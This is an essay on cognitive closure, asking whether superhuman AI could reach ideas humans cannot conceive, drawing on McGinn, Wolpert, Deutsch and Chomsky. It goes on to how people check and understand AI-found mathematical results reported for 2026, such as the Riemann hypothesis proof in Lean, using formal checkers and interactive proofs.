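AI can also get quick feedback on some tasks where people have to wait for it. Forecasting companies give a system only the news from before a past event and ask it to predict the outcome. They then wipe its memory, change its instructions and try again. A human who already knows who won an election can't practise forecasting it. The method works only if the result wasn't in the model's original training data.

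Sotala expected AI to improve on people in two main ways. One is mental simulation, in which an expert imagines how a situation will develop. People's simulations typically involve about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is limited. In one example, a professor predicted how Poland's economy would change after communism from inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He did fairly well, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was reluctant to close factories. A system that could handle thousands of causes could add the government's reluctance to its model and run it again.

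Recognising patterns is the other task where skill above the human level matters most. Software that knew only which Facebook pages people had "liked" described their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. Sotala took this as a sign that a system with more data and better methods may find it easier to predict individual behaviour, which people find hard. A subject can have regular patterns long before anyone can use them. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

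His conclusion that unpredictability would hardly restrict AI in practice is too general. It fits tasks in which an agent can react as events unfold, as a chess player does, but fits poorly when someone must make one large decision long in advance. A model with thousands of causes also needs enough data to estimate the effect of each, and for a rare event such as the end of communism there may be only a handful of examples.

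### Tasks that nobody can score yet

Some tests have become too easy to show how far above people a system is. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that when the best humans and the best models both get full marks, a test cannot distinguish a slightly better mind from a vastly better one. Chess avoids this problem because opponents can always get stronger and handicaps larger.

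Nobody has a good measure of how close people come to the best possible performance in work such as running a company, negotiating a treaty or choosing a research topic. There may be enormous room to improve on human performance in these tasks, or luck may decide most of the results.

Even with a clear score, evidence of greater skill could take years to gather. Suppose a central bank's interest rate decisions turn out well half the time, and a superintelligence could raise that to 60 per cent. It would take about 100 decisions before luck became an unlikely explanation for the difference. A bank that makes eight decisions a year would need more than 12 years, and economists would still have to agree on which decisions had turned out well.

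## Are there questions that humans cannot conceive?

Some philosophers and scientists suspect that there are questions no human could ask, because human minds cannot form the ideas in them. These differ from questions that are only slow to answer, such as whether a central bank's decisions turned out well, which economists can ask even if they need 12 years of data to answer it. If there are questions we cannot ask, a greater mind might discover things that we couldn't even wonder about.

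A question that humans cannot conceive is easy to confuse with more ordinary cases, the simplest of which is a question that nobody has asked yet. In 1500 no one could have asked which gene carries the instructions for making insulin, because no one had the idea of a gene or a hormone. Students now learn about both at school. They can do so with brains no better than those of people in 1500 because they can draw on five centuries of other people's work.

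Other questions are easy to ask but impossible to answer. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022, revised 2024) asks how many cells there were in a particular dinosaur that spent its whole life where his house now stands. The evidence needed to answer this no longer exists, and greater intelligence could not recover it.

An answer can also be too large for anyone to grasp. Suppose that half of two trillion possible drug molecules are safe and half are dangerous, with no pattern to which are which. The shortest complete description of which are safe is a list with one bit per molecule, 1 for safe and 0 for dangerous. The list would fit on a laptop, but reading it nonstop at 10 bits a second would take a person more than 6,000 years. A superintelligence could look up any molecule immediately, but it couldn't find a shorter description either.

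There may be questions that no human could formulate, even with unlimited time, teaching and paper. Nobody can give an example, because that would require formulating the question.

### Minds with built-in limits

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn describes a mind as cognitively closed to a property of the world, or to a theory, if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property or theory. Species may differ in what they are closed to. A monkey may grasp things that a rat can't, but it presumably can't form the idea of an electron, as humans can, even though electrons exist. McGinn sees no guarantee that humans can grasp everything real.

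He believes that humans are closed to the explanation of consciousness, because some natural property of the brain must produce conscious experience and we will never discover what it is. Looking inward shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He also argues from bats, which find their way by listening to echoes. People cannot imagine what this is like for the bat, just as someone blind from birth cannot imagine seeing red. But a complete theory of how brains produce experience would have to explain the bat's experience too, so understanding the theory would apparently require understanding what it is like to be the bat.

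The argument about bats is weaker than it looks, because a theory could state exactly which brain activity produces which experience without enabling anyone to imagine it. For example, a blind neuroscientist could learn what happens in the brain when people see red, and predict correctly when they will report seeing it.

McGinn's main example, consciousness, also raises questions that humans can conceive. He explains how a mind can notice a problem and still be unable to solve it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that all our ideas are copies of things we have perceived. A mind that worked like this could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain why ice melts. It might still notice that melting needs explaining, and the physical world would always puzzle it. McGinn thinks we are in the same position with consciousness.

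Thomas Nagel's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) extends to questions that nobody could formulate. The philosopher Terence Edward sets it out in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009). Some people have a permanent mental age of nine and can never conceive of some things that other adults can. If everyone were like them, those things would still exist. We can then imagine beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above a nine-year-old's, and they might be able to conceive of things that we never could. Edward objects that this only explains why the idea of such limits seems natural, and that Nagel doesn't answer the reasons some philosophers have for thinking the idea makes no sense.

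The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more general reason, summarised in *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020). He argued that every finite mind has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". If he is right, there would also be thoughts that a superintelligence could not think. But a fixed structure does not always restrict what a system can represent. A computer chip has a fixed design and can still run programs that its designers never thought of.

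In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), the linguist Noam Chomsky considers it a truism of biology that there are limits to what humans can conceive. The same genes that make people grow arms and legs prevent them from growing wings. No amount of training will teach a rat to find its way through a maze if the correct turns depend on prime numbers, because rats lack the concept. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. Which questions are mysteries depends on the species. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with sophisticated instruments.

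But people do match them with instruments, and people can fly despite having no wings. Biology clearly limits what a human can do unaided, but the comparison with rats doesn't show whether it also limits what humans can eventually understand with tools, teaching and one another's help, since rats have none of these.

### Why it may be "stupid to be smart"

Wolpert thinks the limits on human thought are severe. He begins by noting that brains use far more energy per gram than most other organs. Evolution has produced eyes and immune systems, both very complicated, in a great many species, but it has hardly ever produced high intelligence. The simplest explanation, he argues, is that intelligence usually does an animal more harm than good, so that in evolutionary terms "it is stupid to be smart". Humans should then have little more than the minimum intelligence needed to survive on the African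 savanna. If understanding all of physical reality takes some further ability that was useless there, we probably lack it.

This argument seems to rule out too much. Quantum physics was also useless on the savanna, and people discovered it. Wolpert raises this objection himself and suggests that tools and culture explain how people made such discoveries. People invented language, writing and computers, which helped them think, and better thinking led to better tools. But he suspects that this process has only enlarged the abilities we started with, without adding completely new ones. Human science would then be a small extension of savanna thinking, and the rest of reality would be out of reach. He offers no direct evidence for this, and it is hard to say what would count as a completely new ability. Reading music might be one, or it might only combine seeing, hearing and counting.

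He also has a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. None of the billions of other species that have lived on Earth could understand all of reality, since none can understand even human science. Laplace, the mathematician who imagined a mind that could see the whole future, had a rule for estimating the chance of an exception after n cases without one:

chance of an exception = 1/(n + 2)

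Counting species is a poor way to estimate whether humans can conceive every question, because we already know that humans are unusual. If only one of a billion species could do so, the chance that it was humans would be about one in a billion by this method. We would calculate the same chance that humans can write, since no other species can.

### What a paramecium cannot ask

The most original part of Wolpert's essay is about the paramecium, a single-celled pond creature. A paramecium cannot answer or even understand questions about physics, and it has no idea of what a question is. People regard questions and answers as indispensable for understanding anything. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality also requires something else, equally basic, that no human brain will ever be able to imagine.

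People might not notice that anything was missing. Wolpert imagines ants working out a theory of the universe in terms of scent trails. The theory could account for everything ants can perceive, and it would seem complete to them.

Wolpert suggests that the form of our mathematics may be a sign of a human limit. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols, and a proof is a finite list of such strings. Human speech and writing have the same form. People developed language for purposes such as boasting round the campfire after a hunt, so Wolpert thinks it would be a strange coincidence if language were also exactly what we need to describe all of reality.

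Other kinds of mathematics might have proofs with infinitely many steps, or even continuous proofs, with a sentence for every point on a line, so that no sentence comes immediately after another. Logicians already study infinitely long sentences, but they do so in ordinary papers, which are finite strings. Wolpert thinks we can only point at such things from outside. He accepts that his own essay, also a finite string, may therefore leave out something that would refute it.

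But the coincidence has a less worrying explanation. Anything with limited time and memory can write down, send or check only finite messages. People would then use finite strings because their own time and memory are limited, and every other physical thinker might have to do the same. Present AI systems do, since everything in a computer's memory is a finite string of ones and zeros. So if finite strings keep us from understanding most of reality, they keep these systems from understanding it too.

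Wolpert expects that within 50 to 100 years people will have created successors with much greater mental abilities, either by redesigning living things or by building AI. He presumes that humans will die out soon afterwards, and he ends by proposing that before they do, they ask their successors whether there are things humans could never conceive.

A "yes" would be hard to check. If the successors could teach us one of the missing ideas, humans could have that idea after all, and if they couldn't, we would have to trust their claim that it exists.

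### Machines with oracles

Wolpert also tries to show mathematically that some minds could be forever beyond others. He supposes that we are a simulation run by a more advanced species, which may itself be simulated by another, and asks whether each species must be able to solve more problems than the ones it simulates. One of his ways of making this precise uses oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer, in a single step, a kind of question that no ordinary program can always answer.

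Turing proved that one such question is whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stops if it finds one. The search could go on forever, but asking the oracle whether the program will stop would show whether such a number exists.

A computer connected to this oracle could solve problems that no ordinary computer can. But it could not always tell whether a computer of its own kind will stop, because Turing's proof applies to those computers too. That problem would take a stronger oracle, and computers connected to the stronger oracle would have the same limit, so the hierarchy of oracles has no top. Wolpert concludes that wherever our minds stand in this hierarchy, minds higher up could solve problems that we never could, however much we improved our own.

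The mathematics is correct, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would be on a higher level of the hierarchy than humans. No known physical machine has the abilities of an oracle. The chips that run AI systems execute ordinary programs, which puts them on the lowest level, together with a laptop and a person with pencil and paper. Adding more chips makes a system faster but doesn't move it to a higher level.

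Wolpert describes other hierarchies with similar weaknesses. In one, each oracle quickly solves problems that could be solved without it, only more slowly. Another adds new axioms to mathematics to settle statements that the old ones leave unproved, but people can add axioms as well as an AI can. He also predicts that networks of AIs making automatic contracts with one another will behave in ways that people can't compute even in theory, but Turing's result shows that this is already true of some ordinary programs.

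An oracle would answer questions that humans can ask. If someone built one, a person could type questions into it as easily as an AI could. Wolpert sets the hierarchies aside later in the essay because he can describe them, and he is looking for things that nobody could describe.

### Can people think anything that a machine can?

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, denies that AI could think thoughts that humans cannot. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a suitable set of basic operations can imitate any other. Brains can carry out those operations, so he concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can" (an AGI is an AI as general as a person). In his view, the only differences would be in speed and memory, which people can make up for with technology.

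Engineers could build any digital computer from enough copies of a part that does one simple operation: it takes two binary digits and gives 0 when both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Anyone with a pencil can do this operation in a second or so. People are therefore computationally universal, which means that, given enough paper and time, they could work through every step of any program that an AI runs.

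If Deutsch is right, comparisons with animals are misleading. Boudry and colleagues compare an adding machine, which can only add, with a general-purpose computer, which descends from such machines but can run any program. Other animals may resemble the adding machine while humans resemble the computer. Rats would then be unable to understand prime numbers, but a superintelligence could not surpass humans in the same way.

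Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that human brains had evolved for slow movement and weak gravity, and that humans would never understand curved space or quantum physics. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since. This is good evidence against inferring the limits of human science from the conditions in which people evolved, but it doesn't show that there are no limits, because we can list the difficult ideas that people eventually reached but not any that they never will.

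Deutsch also argues, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, and that every thinking being must do it in fundamentally the same way. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he compares a world that only superhumans could explain to a world full of gods and magic. The comparison is unfair to McGinn, who insists that consciousness has a natural explanation and says only that humans can't grasp it. Two thinkers can also use the same method with very different results, just as most mathematicians guess and criticise without ever proving a famous theorem.

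Chomsky replied to Deutsch that an endless series of better explanations could still leave things out, because "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". For example, English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is in Greek. This argument fails as an answer to computational universality, since a universal computer can run every possible program, not just infinitely many. But it is a sound point about explanations, because people could keep finding new ones forever without reaching one that another kind of mind would find obvious.

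### Is following the steps the same as understanding?

Deutsch accepts that a real brain has limited time and memory. In an article for the Oxford Martin School, he says that a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical process "provided it is given enough time and memory". In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he agreed that many travelling salesman problems would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. But machines already calculate far faster than people. A person doing one calculation a second would need about 63 million years to do what a recent AI chip does in one second.

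The more serious problem is that someone who carries out a program need not understand it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. By following the rules, the man writes sensible answers to questions in Chinese without understanding the questions or the answers. Some philosophers reply that the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself still does not. Similarly, a person who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand might not understand what it was doing, even if the person, the program and the paper together did.

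Someone can fail to understand an explanation even if every idea in it is familiar. Edward describes a child who plays chess and watches one player resign. The players show the child on the board how the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child can't follow the explanation, and further tests show that the child never will, except in simple positions. The child knows what every piece does but can't keep track of so many possibilities at once. This is perhaps also why Halford's academics could not interpret interactions of five variables.

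Deutsch's remedy is to use technology to give people more speed and memory. A notebook or an ordinary computer doesn't solve the problem, because the person still has to understand the result. A device that became part of the brain might do better, but it is unclear whether its user would still be human in the sense that matters here. Edward points out that Nagel's "us" covers only people whose minds are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's own. Deutsch would count someone with a greatly enlarged mind as a person, while Nagel would say that they had stopped being one of us. Much of this is a disagreement about words. It makes little practical difference to people without the device whether a machine or a person with the device understands the answer.

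### Truths that nobody could translate

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that it makes sense to talk of truths we could never express. He started from an idea of the logician Alfred Tarski. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. To say what makes it true, an English speaker has to use an English sentence that means the same. Davidson concluded that we have no understanding of truth apart from translation.

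Suppose someone says that signals from a distant planet are full of truths that no human language could express. On Davidson's view, we don't know what "truths" means here, because we cannot say what would make any of them true.

One reply is that we might have other evidence. If the aliens used their signals to organise the building of starships, we could reasonably conclude that the signals contained knowledge, even though we couldn't read them. Watching the aliens' behaviour might help us begin a translation, as Davidson would expect, but we might not be able to finish it.

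Edward replies that a perfect translation might not help. The players gave their explanation in a language the child spoke. Similarly, every sentence of a superintelligence's theory could have an English translation that no human could follow. Davidson can accept this, since he only denied that there are truths we couldn't state. His argument therefore gives us reason to doubt that a greater mind would have wholly alien ideas, but not to expect that we could understand what it told us.

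The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Boudry and colleagues quote, thought that naming a question as one humans will never answer makes them more likely to answer it, because "you raise a topic of investigation". This is a fair objection to McGinn, who declared consciousness insoluble when brain science was still young. It doesn't apply to questions that nobody can formulate, since nobody can start investigating them.

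Dennett also rejected the assumption that understanding has to happen inside one head. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, which took thousands of people and an enormous machine, but the physicists understand it between them. So McGinn's single baffled thinker is a poor guide to what science can do. Sharing the work helps less with an explanation like the one the child couldn't follow. A hundred such children could each learn a different part, and perhaps none would see why the checkmate was unavoidable.

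### Having a theory and grasping it

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "understand", which *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes. People have representational access to something if they can produce a true theory of it. They have a psychological grasp of the theory if it makes intuitive sense to them, and they can have either kind of understanding without the other.

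| | The theory makes intuitive sense | The theory doesn't make intuitive sense |
|---|---|---|
| **People can find the true theory** | The Earth goes round the Sun | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |
| **People cannot find the true theory** | They may be satisfied with a false one | The true one would baffle them even if someone handed it to them |

People can reason about things they can't intuit. Hardly anyone can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, but most people can follow a calculation of how many edges it has. We can label the corners of a square with two binary digits (00, 01, 10 and 11) and those of a cube with three. A tesseract has a corner for every string of four digits, which makes 16. Two corners share an edge if their strings differ in exactly one digit, so four edges meet at each corner. Multiplying 16 by 4 counts every edge twice, so there are 32 edges.

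Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confuses the two kinds of understanding. He argues that people can never find the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence is that the subject bewilders him. Quantum mechanics is bewildering too, because it describes a particle as being in two places at once, yet physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions. Bewilderment is therefore weak evidence that people cannot find a theory.

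Chomsky and Deutsch also mean different things by understanding the world, so both can be right. Chomsky asks for a psychological grasp of it, while Deutsch asks for a theory that accounts for it. According to Chomsky, Galileo and his successors thought they understood something only if they could imagine a machine that did it, with parts pushing on other parts. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself called "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. Physicists used his theory anyway and eventually stopped worrying about this. Chomsky says they had quietly lowered their aim from making sense of the world to making sense of theories about it. Gravity remains a mystery by his standard, but by Deutsch's, Newton explained a great deal about it and Einstein explained more.

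Even the lack of an intuitive grasp may not be permanent. Boudry and colleagues point out that people once found it absurd that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill. Students of quantum mechanics begin by trusting the equations, but with experience they can often sense that an answer is wrong before they find the mistake, partly because they learn to think of quantum states as waves. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect the limits of understanding to feel more like a swamp than a wall, with each step taking more effort but none impossible.

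Even a subject that humans could understand in principle can take more than one lifetime to learn. A list of a trillion exceptions is an extreme case. People could store it and use it, but no amount of experience would make it intuitive, because it contains no pattern to learn.

The distinction between having a theory and grasping it does not help with questions that nobody could formulate, because people would have neither the theory nor a grasp of it. Vlerick and Boudry say they have shown only that McGinn's argument does not prove the human mind is closed to some things, not that it is open to everything.

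### What evidence could there be?

People who believe in cognitive closure have to concede that they cannot name a question beyond human conception, that feeling baffled proves little, and that humans with computers are not in the position of rats. Deutsch's side has to accept that universality means only that people could work through any program if they had more time than they do, and that working through a program is different from understanding it.

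Neither side can fairly demand proof from the other. Boudry and colleagues say that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring us closer to a solution. Nobody could ever show that, nor could anyone show that some combination will always work. A missing idea might leave no gap for us to notice, just as the ants' theory of scent trails would seem complete to them.

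Individual cases are easier to test. Chomsky thinks experiments could help find the boundary between problems and mysteries, and the research on rats suggests how one might work. An AI could search for tasks that it learns easily and people do not. Researchers would then teach volunteers these tasks for as long as possible, with notes, diagrams and computers, and record how their scores changed. If the scores rose slowly but steadily, the obstacle would probably be time or memory. If they stayed at the level of chance however the volunteers were taught, as the rats' did, that would be evidence of closure. The evidence would be stronger if the AI's solution was short, since people can fail to learn a long one simply because of its length.

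A better teacher might later find a way to explain the task, and a single volunteer who learned it would show that the human mind was not closed to it. A claim of closure is therefore much easier to refute than to confirm.

Evidence for questions that nobody could formulate would have to be indirect. Wolpert suggests that some of what we call random may only seem so because we lack the mental ability to understand it. Physicists can predict what share of a lump of uranium will decay in a given time, for example, but they regard the timing of any one atom's decay as chance. If a machine regularly predicted that timing, it would have found something about the world that present physics leaves out. People would then know where to look and could ask the machine to explain. If the best human physicists worked on its explanation for generations and got nowhere, a plausible reason would be that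 human minds cannot understand it.

No machine has yet done anything like this. The nearest thing to a test is in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems found proofs that people had failed to find for decades, and mathematicians can now try to understand them.

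## Can people check and understand what AI has discovered?

The problems that AI solved in 2026 include the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Whether people can keep up with such results depends on whether keeping up means checking that a result is true, following why it is true, or using the idea for something new. Each of these takes more knowledge than the one before.

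### Hard to find, easy to check

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A very small one has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). For decades nobody could find one with 668 rows. The number of ways to fill a grid of that size has more than 134,000 digits, so trying them all is hopeless. But a laptop can check a finished grid in about a second by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), mathematicians working with Claude have now found Hadamard matrices for all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known.

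The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July in a similar way. It is about rules that take three numbers (or any other fixed number of them) and turn them into three new ones by adding and multiplying. We can think of such a rule as moving the points of a space. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule never flattens or folds space, so near each point another rule can undo it. The conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its general form, was that a single rule of the same kind could then undo it everywhere.

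Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a rule that nothing can undo:

F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z), where u = 1 + xy

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot be reversed. Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm in a few minutes that the three points end up in the same place. The Jacobian conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it is still open in two. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, several mathematicians, two of them famous, had claimed to prove the conjecture, and every proof contained a subtle error.

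Each of the three formulas in the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture could have up to 120 coefficients, and more than 1,300 coefficients of the determinant might have to cancel out. Terence Tao uses a count like this in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, to conclude that brute force was highly unlikely to find the example. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, was not very impressed, but he underrates the search when he says that there are a great many polynomials, which are hard for people to check but not for machines.

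In the announcement, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew with asking about the Jacobian conjecture and Claude with the work that led to the formula (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

### A proof of 17 million lines

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 and about 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to a given number. There are 78,498 up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number, which for a million is 1,000. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of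 the zeta function, which equals zero at certain points in a plane. He proposed that all of these points, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude in about six weeks. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and didn't publish a paper. The next day the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

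No person had read those lines. A small program called the kernel does Lean's checking by testing whether each step follows from earlier ones under a few fixed rules of logic. It doesn't need to understand the proof, just as a clerk can check a page of sums without knowing what the money was for. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel is short enough for experts to inspect, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Two of the checkers used in November also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

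Much of the original turned out to be unnecessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released two versions that prove the same theorems, one with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. Alpöge said on 23 November that the 250,000-page written draft mentioned in many news reports had been a joke.

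### Questioning a stronger mind

Lean can check a proof only if the whole proof is written out. In the 1980s computer scientists found that a checker with little computing power can verify a claim from much less than a full written proof if it can question the prover. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that can do only quick calculations. The prover may lie, and the verifier chooses some of its questions at random.

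Suppose the prover claims to have added up the values of 3xy + 2x + y for every combination in which x and y are 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the right total is 9. The verifier could easily add four numbers, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰. The verifier does this instead:

1. Ask for the sum over both values of y, with x left as a letter. The honest answer is 7x + 1. Setting x to 0 and then 1 gives 1 and 8, which add up to 9 as claimed.
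2. Choose a random number for x, such as 5. The answer 7x + 1 then gives 36, so the prover is now committed to a smaller claim, that the two values with x = 5 add up to 36.
3. Ask for the expression with x = 5 and y left as a letter. The honest answer is 16y + 10. Setting y to 0 and then 1 gives 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
4. Choose a random number for y, such as 7. The answer 16y + 10 gives 122. The verifier then calculates 3xy + 2x + y directly for x = 5 and y = 7, and also gets 122.

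A prover who claimed that the total was 10 would need a false first answer, such as 8x + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a false answer will almost certainly be wrong at a random x. At x = 5, this one gives 41 instead of 36, and the prover has to defend a second false claim, which the direct calculation at the end will almost certainly expose. If the verifier picks each number from a million possibilities, the prover's chance of escaping is at most 2 in a million. For a similar expression with 100 variables, the verifier needs only 100 rounds, and that chance is still at most 1 in 10,000.

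In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved which problems this method can check. His theorem, written IP = PSPACE, is that two classes of problems are the same. IP contains the problems whose answers a fast verifier can check by questioning a prover. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One such problem is working out who will win the board game Hex from a given position if both sides play perfectly. A superintelligence that had solved a huge Hex board could convince someone with a laptop that White wins, and that person might still have no idea how to play the winning moves.

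The theorem doesn't help the prover find the answer, which may take longer than the age of the universe. It also depends on the prover being unable to predict the verifier's numbers. A prover who knew that x would be 5 could choose a false answer that gives the right value at 5.

### What a checker cannot confirm

These methods can check only statements that can be made precise, such as "this program never divides by zero". If a superintelligence said "this treaty will keep the peace" or "this is the best line of research", people would have to judge the claim by evidence and argument, as they do now, because neither statement can be made precise.

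A precise statement may also differ from the intended one. If a Lean file defined a prime as an even number, Lean would accept a proof that every prime is even. In April 2025 Bridger Logan posted *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* and said it compiled fully with no missing steps, but he later called the first version more of a sketch.

For Alpöge's proof, this risk is small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. But the risk returns with each new result. On 29 November, Axiom Math extended the method to a wider family of functions, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Its Lean file assumes three published theorems, and people have to compare the Lean versions with the originals.

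### Following the Riemann proof

At first almost nobody could say why the proof worked. The London mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). Stanford's Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand (Off the Kuff, *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*).

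Alpöge could describe the plan. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement for a simpler kind of number system. His argument uses functions that are zero many times over at the same point, as x³ is at 0, and mathematicians find these by differentiating. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, so Alpöge substituted a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that he steered the work to the right setting and that Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For a sum over numbers up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or about 1,000 when X is a million.

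Others began to explain the details within days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo broke the main argument into 15 steps. By 22 November his account was 265 pages long, though it still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, follow the argument step by step, but AI did much of the writing and no person has reviewed either in full.

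MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes the shortest account, a six-page note of 2 December by Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley. Holtz evaluates a weighted sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She proves that if the sum stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because a single zero off the critical line would push the sum above it. She does not prove the hardest part, that the sum stays below the limit, and instead refers readers to the Lean proof.

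After two weeks, specialists could follow the plan and one end of the argument. That is quick for the subject, and it is too early to conclude that the rest is beyond them. Mathematicians are also used to proofs that no individual has followed in full. In 1976 they proved, with the help of programs that checked thousands of cases, that four colours are enough for any map. Buzzard told Live Science, in *'Proof by intimidation'*, that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part.

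### Short proofs can be baffling too

The Jacobian counterexample fits on one line, but that line doesn't explain why it works. Tao's explanation starts from multiplying polynomials. The product (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) splits into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, because any of the three brackets can be the linear factor, so multiplication sends three different pairs to the same result. But if the two factors share no root and the pair changes very slightly, the new product is still enough to tell which root belongs to which factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible near each such pair but not overall, which is what a counterexample needs.

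These pairs have five coefficients, so they form a five-dimensional space. Tao adds two conditions to reduce it to three dimensions. The resulting space looks curved, but for one choice of condition, polynomials can straighten it into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Even so, he can now derive an example that at first looked like a miracle, and he wrote his explanation within days of the announcement.

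The invariant subspace problem shows that an AI's proof can also be both short and readable. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place, and so does the plane of its equator, although the points in that plane move around. Mathematicians call such parts invariant subspaces. For decades they had asked whether every operator, a rule that moves points in a similarly regular way, must leave some part of its space in place other than the central point and the whole space. The question was still open for operators on Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles, and it covered only operators that stretch lengths by a limited factor.

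In December a five-page paper by an internal Claude model proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) describes the construction. It starts with operators on small spaces that send every point to zero when applied enough times, then joins them into larger and larger spaces, with slight disturbances at each stage, until in the limit no part stays in place. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed it and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself reran the Lean proof with three separate kernels and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which people had found counterexamples long before.

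### Yampolskiy's two limits

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that some of a superintelligence's decisions will always be impossible to explain. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it.

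His example is an AI that approves or rejects mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. It could list all hundred with their weights, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from the list. Or it could name the two most important, but the other 98 also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different.

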